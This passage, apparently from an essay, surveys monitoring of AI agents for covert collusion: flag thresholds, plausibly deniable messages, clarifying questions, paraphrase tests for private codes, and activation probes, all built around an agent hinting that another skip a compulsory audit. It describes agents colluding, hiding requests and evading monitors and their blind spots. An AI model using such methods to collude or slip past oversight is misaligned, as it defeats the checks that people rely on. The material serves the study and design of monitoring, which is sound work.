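Whether a remark justifies a flag depends on what the flag triggers. Suppose a miss costs $5,000. If a flag only makes someone check that the audit ran, which costs $20, the threshold is 0.4%, and a single remark is enough. The company would check about 66 innocent agents for each guilty one, but those checks would cost about $1,300, less than the miss they prevent. If a flag suspends the agent, which costs $2,000 when the agent is innocent, the threshold is 29%, and the company should wait for three independent remarks.

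In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) makes a similar argument about law, where civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not. A doctor deciding on surgery would consider how much it helps the sick and harms the healthy, not only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill.

Published scores for monitors usually leave out the downsides of intervening. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the AUC does this and also covers many thresholds nobody would use. Gao describes two alternatives: state the downsides and benefits and find the threshold that best balances them, or set a maximum false-positive rate and catch as many guilty cases as possible within it.

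*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) takes the second approach, allowing at most 10% of harmless cases to be flagged. It avoids the F1 score because that score depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is much rarer in deployment than in a benchmark. If one agent in 1,000 is guilty, a 10% limit still allows about 100 false flags for every correct one.

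People may stop reading such flags. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day, gave up on the alerting system and went back to inspecting the data by hand. When the alerts were uninteresting, they couldn't tell whether it was a calm day or the threshold was badly set. If checking false flags leads people to ignore the others, $20 greatly understates the cost of each check.

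A lower threshold also flags messages with lower likelihood ratios, which innocent senders write nearly as often as guilty ones do. As the threshold drops, a monitor might first flag "The audit always holds us up", then "We're cutting it fine today", and eventually "Any idea how long the audit will take?" The last is a polite request for an estimate, so the extra flags would fall mostly on ordinary polite messages.

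Kaplow explains that a lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones that someone might mistake for them. If a company retrains or replaces flagged agents, its agents may stop mentioning slow audits, including audits that need fixing.

Self-censorship by innocent agents would distort the monitor's statistics and make it appear more accurate. If innocent agents cut their complaints from 5% to 1%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 15 to 76, and one complaint would put the probability of guilt at 7%.

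### Failing to understand and lacking grounds to act

A monitor might ignore the audit remark by classifying it as small talk about schedules. Or it might recognise a possible request, estimate the probability of guilt at 1.5%, and treat that as too low to act on.

The first monitor infers a likelihood ratio of 1 when it should be 15. A stronger model, more context or an explicit model of the speaker could correct that error. The second monitor already has the right ratio, so better inference would usually leave it unchanged.

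*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad et al., 2026) found that language models acting as observers usually recognised a vague proposal to collude but penalised it less than an open one. That leniency may be sensible or excessive, depending on how common guilty senders are and how much harm a penalty does.

A designer can diagnose a monitor's problem by planting remarks with a known meaning, then asking the monitor what the sender wants the reader to do and, separately, how often innocent senders would write the same thing. If the monitor gets the sender's goal wrong, it needs better inference. If it gets the goal right and its frequency estimates match the message logs, the designer needs more evidence or a less disruptive response.

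### How much a deniable message can convey

In *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026) ask how much a sender can tell a receiver when an outside observer sees both the message and what the receiver does next. In one benign example, a compliance officer wants to act on an employee's report of misconduct without exposing the employee.

The receiver also has some public information, such as an inspection report. The model places two constraints on the sender:

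- Secrecy: the sender's message is equally likely whatever the true state of affairs, so the message alone tells the observer nothing about it.
- Plausible deniability: whatever the receiver does, someone with reasonable preferences could have done the same on the public information alone.

A message that is uninformative on its own can still inform the receiver if it is correlated with the public information in a way that only the sender and receiver know. The table applies one of the paper's numerical examples to the officer. The chances of a reassuring, mixed or alarming inspection report are 60%, 20% and 20% if misconduct is minor, 30%, 30% and 40% if it is moderate, and 10%, 20% and 70% if it is serious. The employee's reporting channel has five routine messages, and the last three columns show what the officer can conclude. A dash marks a combination that never occurs.

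| Message | Chance at every level of misconduct | After a reassuring report | After a mixed report | After an alarming report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Any level | – | – |
| 2 | 20% | Minor or moderate | Serious | – |
| 3 | 30% | Minor | Moderate | Serious |
| 4 | 20% | – | Minor | Moderate or serious |
| 5 | 20% | – | – | Any level |

An observer who sees only message 3 learns nothing about the misconduct, because the employee sends that message 30% of the time at every level of misconduct. An officer who also has an alarming report can conclude that the misconduct is serious.

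The main result applies when public information points in one direction. For example, the worse the misconduct, the less likely a reassuring report is. After such a report, the most informative message that satisfies both constraints can reveal at most whether the misconduct is above or below some cutoff. Suppose the officer would normally open a routine inquiry. A reassuring report can justify that or something milder, whatever the officer's exact preferences. If a message revealed that the misconduct was serious, the officer would want to do more than the report could justify. The message can therefore strengthen or weaken the response the report supports, but it can't reverse it.

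A mixed report is most likely when misconduct is moderate, so it doesn't point in one direction. Reasonable officers could react to it by doing more or doing less, so deniability places no limit on the message, which in this example reveals the exact level of misconduct.

By the same reasoning, the audit agent would have an innocent explanation for a light audit if the public test results were good, but not if they were bad. A monitor should look for actions that go against the public evidence, and expect hidden goals to be hardest to detect when that evidence is mixed.

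The result depends on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for AI agents. One assumption is that the observer doesn't know how the sender's message relates to the public information. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could learn a fixed relationship by watching repeated exchanges, so their model fits best when the relationship changes or the exchange happens only once.

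The receiver's exact preferences must also be private, although everyone knows that worse misconduct calls for a stronger response. A company can learn a lot about its audit agent's preferences by rerunning it on the same test results without the release agent's remark. If the audit agent then runs a full audit every time, it is a poor excuse to say that a reasonable auditor might have run a light one after seeing the results.

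In this model, a request is also deniable as long as an innocent explanation is possible, however unlikely, but a monitor can consider how likely that explanation is. One light audit after good test results is weak evidence, but 20 in a row might be far above the agent's usual rate.

Finally, the theory assumes that the sender and receiver share a rule that the observer lacks. The audit remark needs no such rule, because anyone can work out why an agent might say it. Its likelihood ratio for a guilty sender is 15, so it is informative by itself. The theory is a better guide to what two agents with a private understanding could achieve than to an ordinary hint.

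Cheng and colleagues mention the case of Martha Stewart, who attracted attention by selling all her shares in the company ImClone shortly before bad news about it became public. Stewart said there was a prior agreement to sell if the price fell below $60, which would have explained the sale without a private tip. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the agreement was fabricated. Investigators could test her explanation because it referred to something outside the conversation.

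### Records and clarifying questions

A sender's record can show whether a remark is a habit or a response to something. Suppose the company reruns old audits and finds that the release agent complained before 60% of its flawed releases and 5% of its sound ones. A complaint from this agent is then 12 times as likely before a flawed release as before a sound one, which nobody could have known from the wording.

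Monitors need a method for using a longer record as well as the record itself. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task across several code changes. The only monitor that caught the task kept a running account of suspicious behaviour, while those that were just given more history missed it.

Checking records costs money, and the evidence often comes too late. A monitor that needs three releases to recognise a pattern will let at least two of them through. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors on whether their first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than when it achieved the harmful goal. All the monitors were poor at flagging within that period when users had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

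A clarifying question can produce evidence sooner. The audit agent could answer the remark with "I'm running the full audit unless you have a waiver. Do you have one?" This wording is safer than "Do you want me to skip it?", which sounds like an offer to skip the audit.

A "no" would reveal little about the release agent's goal, for the reason Peet gave about the driver's denial. The question is still useful because it makes the release agent commit to a meaning, even if it had left its meaning open to see how the audit agent would react. After a "no", the audit agent can't say that it took the remark for a request.

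Questions also take time, and they warn a guilty sender that someone is suspicious. If 5% of innocent agents complain, a company with 100,000 agents would ask roughly 5,000 unnecessary questions per round of releases. An audit agent trying to help the sender would not ask, so a separate program would have to. Requiring every sender to state on a form whether the audit should run in full, and who approved any exception, would take a little of everyone's time but would not single out agents that complain.

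### What the recipient does next

In the worked example, a hint from a guilty agent had a 50% chance of getting the audit skipped. If audit agents skip only 1% of audits after an innocent remark, a skipped audit has a likelihood ratio of 50. Together, the remark and the skipped audit raise the probability that the release agent wanted the audit skipped from 1.5% to about 43%.

However, a monitor that can see the skipped audit hardly needs the remark, because skipping a compulsory audit breaks the rules whether or not anyone asked for it. The remark mainly helps to establish who else was involved.

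Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging an agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks split into steps and 0.99 on malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Monitors that judged the conversation's content scored only 0.52 on the hidden instructions. A language model generated much of the test material, so the exact scores may not carry over to real agents. Using evidence from actions also means either holding each release until someone confirms the audit or finding out about the audit after the release has gone out.

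*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a recipient is responding to a private code. An investigator rewords the sender's message without changing its meaning, then replays the recipient's logged prompt with each version. The investigator also gives both versions to a fresh copy of the same model that lacks the recipient's private instructions and notes. If only the recipient's behaviour changes with the wording, the wording probably carried a code.

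The test measures each change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. Suppose the partner lowers its price 80% of the time after the original message and 20% after the reworded one, and otherwise keeps it the same. The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price 50% of the time after either message, its distance is 0, and the difference between the two agents' distances is 0.6.

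In a simulated market, the difference was 0.59 when two sellers had a code and between −0.10 and −0.01 in three conditions without a code. A language model that read only one seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets for collusion. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding, because innocent sellers talked openly about minimum prices.

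Denamganaï acknowledges that the test misses signals carried by a message's meaning, such as the audit remark. "Audits regularly delay our releases, don't they?" hints at the same request as the original remark, so a willing audit agent would react to both in the same way and the test would show no difference.

An investigator could instead replace the remark with "The release is ready for you" and see whether the audit agent now runs the audit. That would show whether the remark influenced the agent, but an innocent complaint can influence someone too. Both versions of the test need complete, replayable logs and a lot of computing. Denamganaï collected 7,360 replies to test 160 turns in the later markets. That experiment also used a scripted sender, one simple code and agents that did not try to defeat the test.

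### Looking inside the agents

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Several research groups have trained probes to detect collusion, with nearly perfect scores. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that some of these scores are misleading. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

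In one experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds before voting. Some agents received a private instruction to push the group towards the wrong option. Others received the same instruction with a note saying they had decided to refuse. A previously published type of probe could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUC 0.46).

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00). But when they removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.61. It had mostly been detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision, which is similar to Amram's problem with the vague header. A company that used such a probe could flag agents that had received a bad instruction and refused it.

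They also gave agents the instruction and let them choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on those choices still had an AUC of 0.73 without the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision. Before the vote, the best version caught 45% of collusion attempts with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one group in 1,000 were colluding, only about 4% of the groups this probe flagged would be colluding.

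That is weak evidence, but the public discussion often contained even less. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option before the vote. A classifier that used every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-positive rate. With so little evidence in the messages, a better theory of implicature or a lower threshold would not help a monitor much.

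Probes can also examine the agent that receives a request. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent repeatedly pressed another for a secret that the second agent had orders not to share. Just before the second agent wrote each output, a probe predicted whether that output would reveal the secret. For the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of outputs in conversations where the agent never gave in. The likelihood ratio is about 15, the same as for the audit remark. About 24% of the flagged outputs were real leaks, but that share would probably be lower in ordinary work, where leaks should be far rarer than in the experiment.

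How much these false alarms matter depends on what a flag does. Conversations in which the agent refused throughout had a median of 23 outputs that the probe could flag. At a false-positive rate of 5% per output, 59% of these conversations had at least one flag. The figure would have been 69% if flags were independent, but they tended to cluster. If each flag stopped the agent, the probe would interrupt most agents that were doing the right thing. Raising the threshold so that the probe stopped only about one in 20 of them reduced the share of leaks it caught to 26%.

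Raghav's probe also failed to distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. Its scores typically did not change when Raghav replayed leaks under a rule that allowed sharing. A similar probe on the audit agent might detect that the agent was about to skip an audit, but not whether it had a valid waiver.

Probes need access to a model's activations, which outside customers can't get for most commercial models. Probes may also add little to what the text alone reveals. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for Raghav's probe and 0.75 for a language-model monitor that wasn't trained on them. Most of the improvement over the monitor came from having labelled examples. A company could collect these for its own agents, but it would have to know which past requests were made with bad intent.

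Raghav also tried stopping the agent only when both the probe and a text monitor raised a flag. With the same limit on interruptions, the best combination caught nine of the 38 leaks, one fewer than the probe alone. Both detectors read the same input, so adding the text monitor helped little. Raghav recommends sending flags to a reviewer with different information, such as the agent's draft reply. For the audit agent, that information could be the log showing whether the audit ran.
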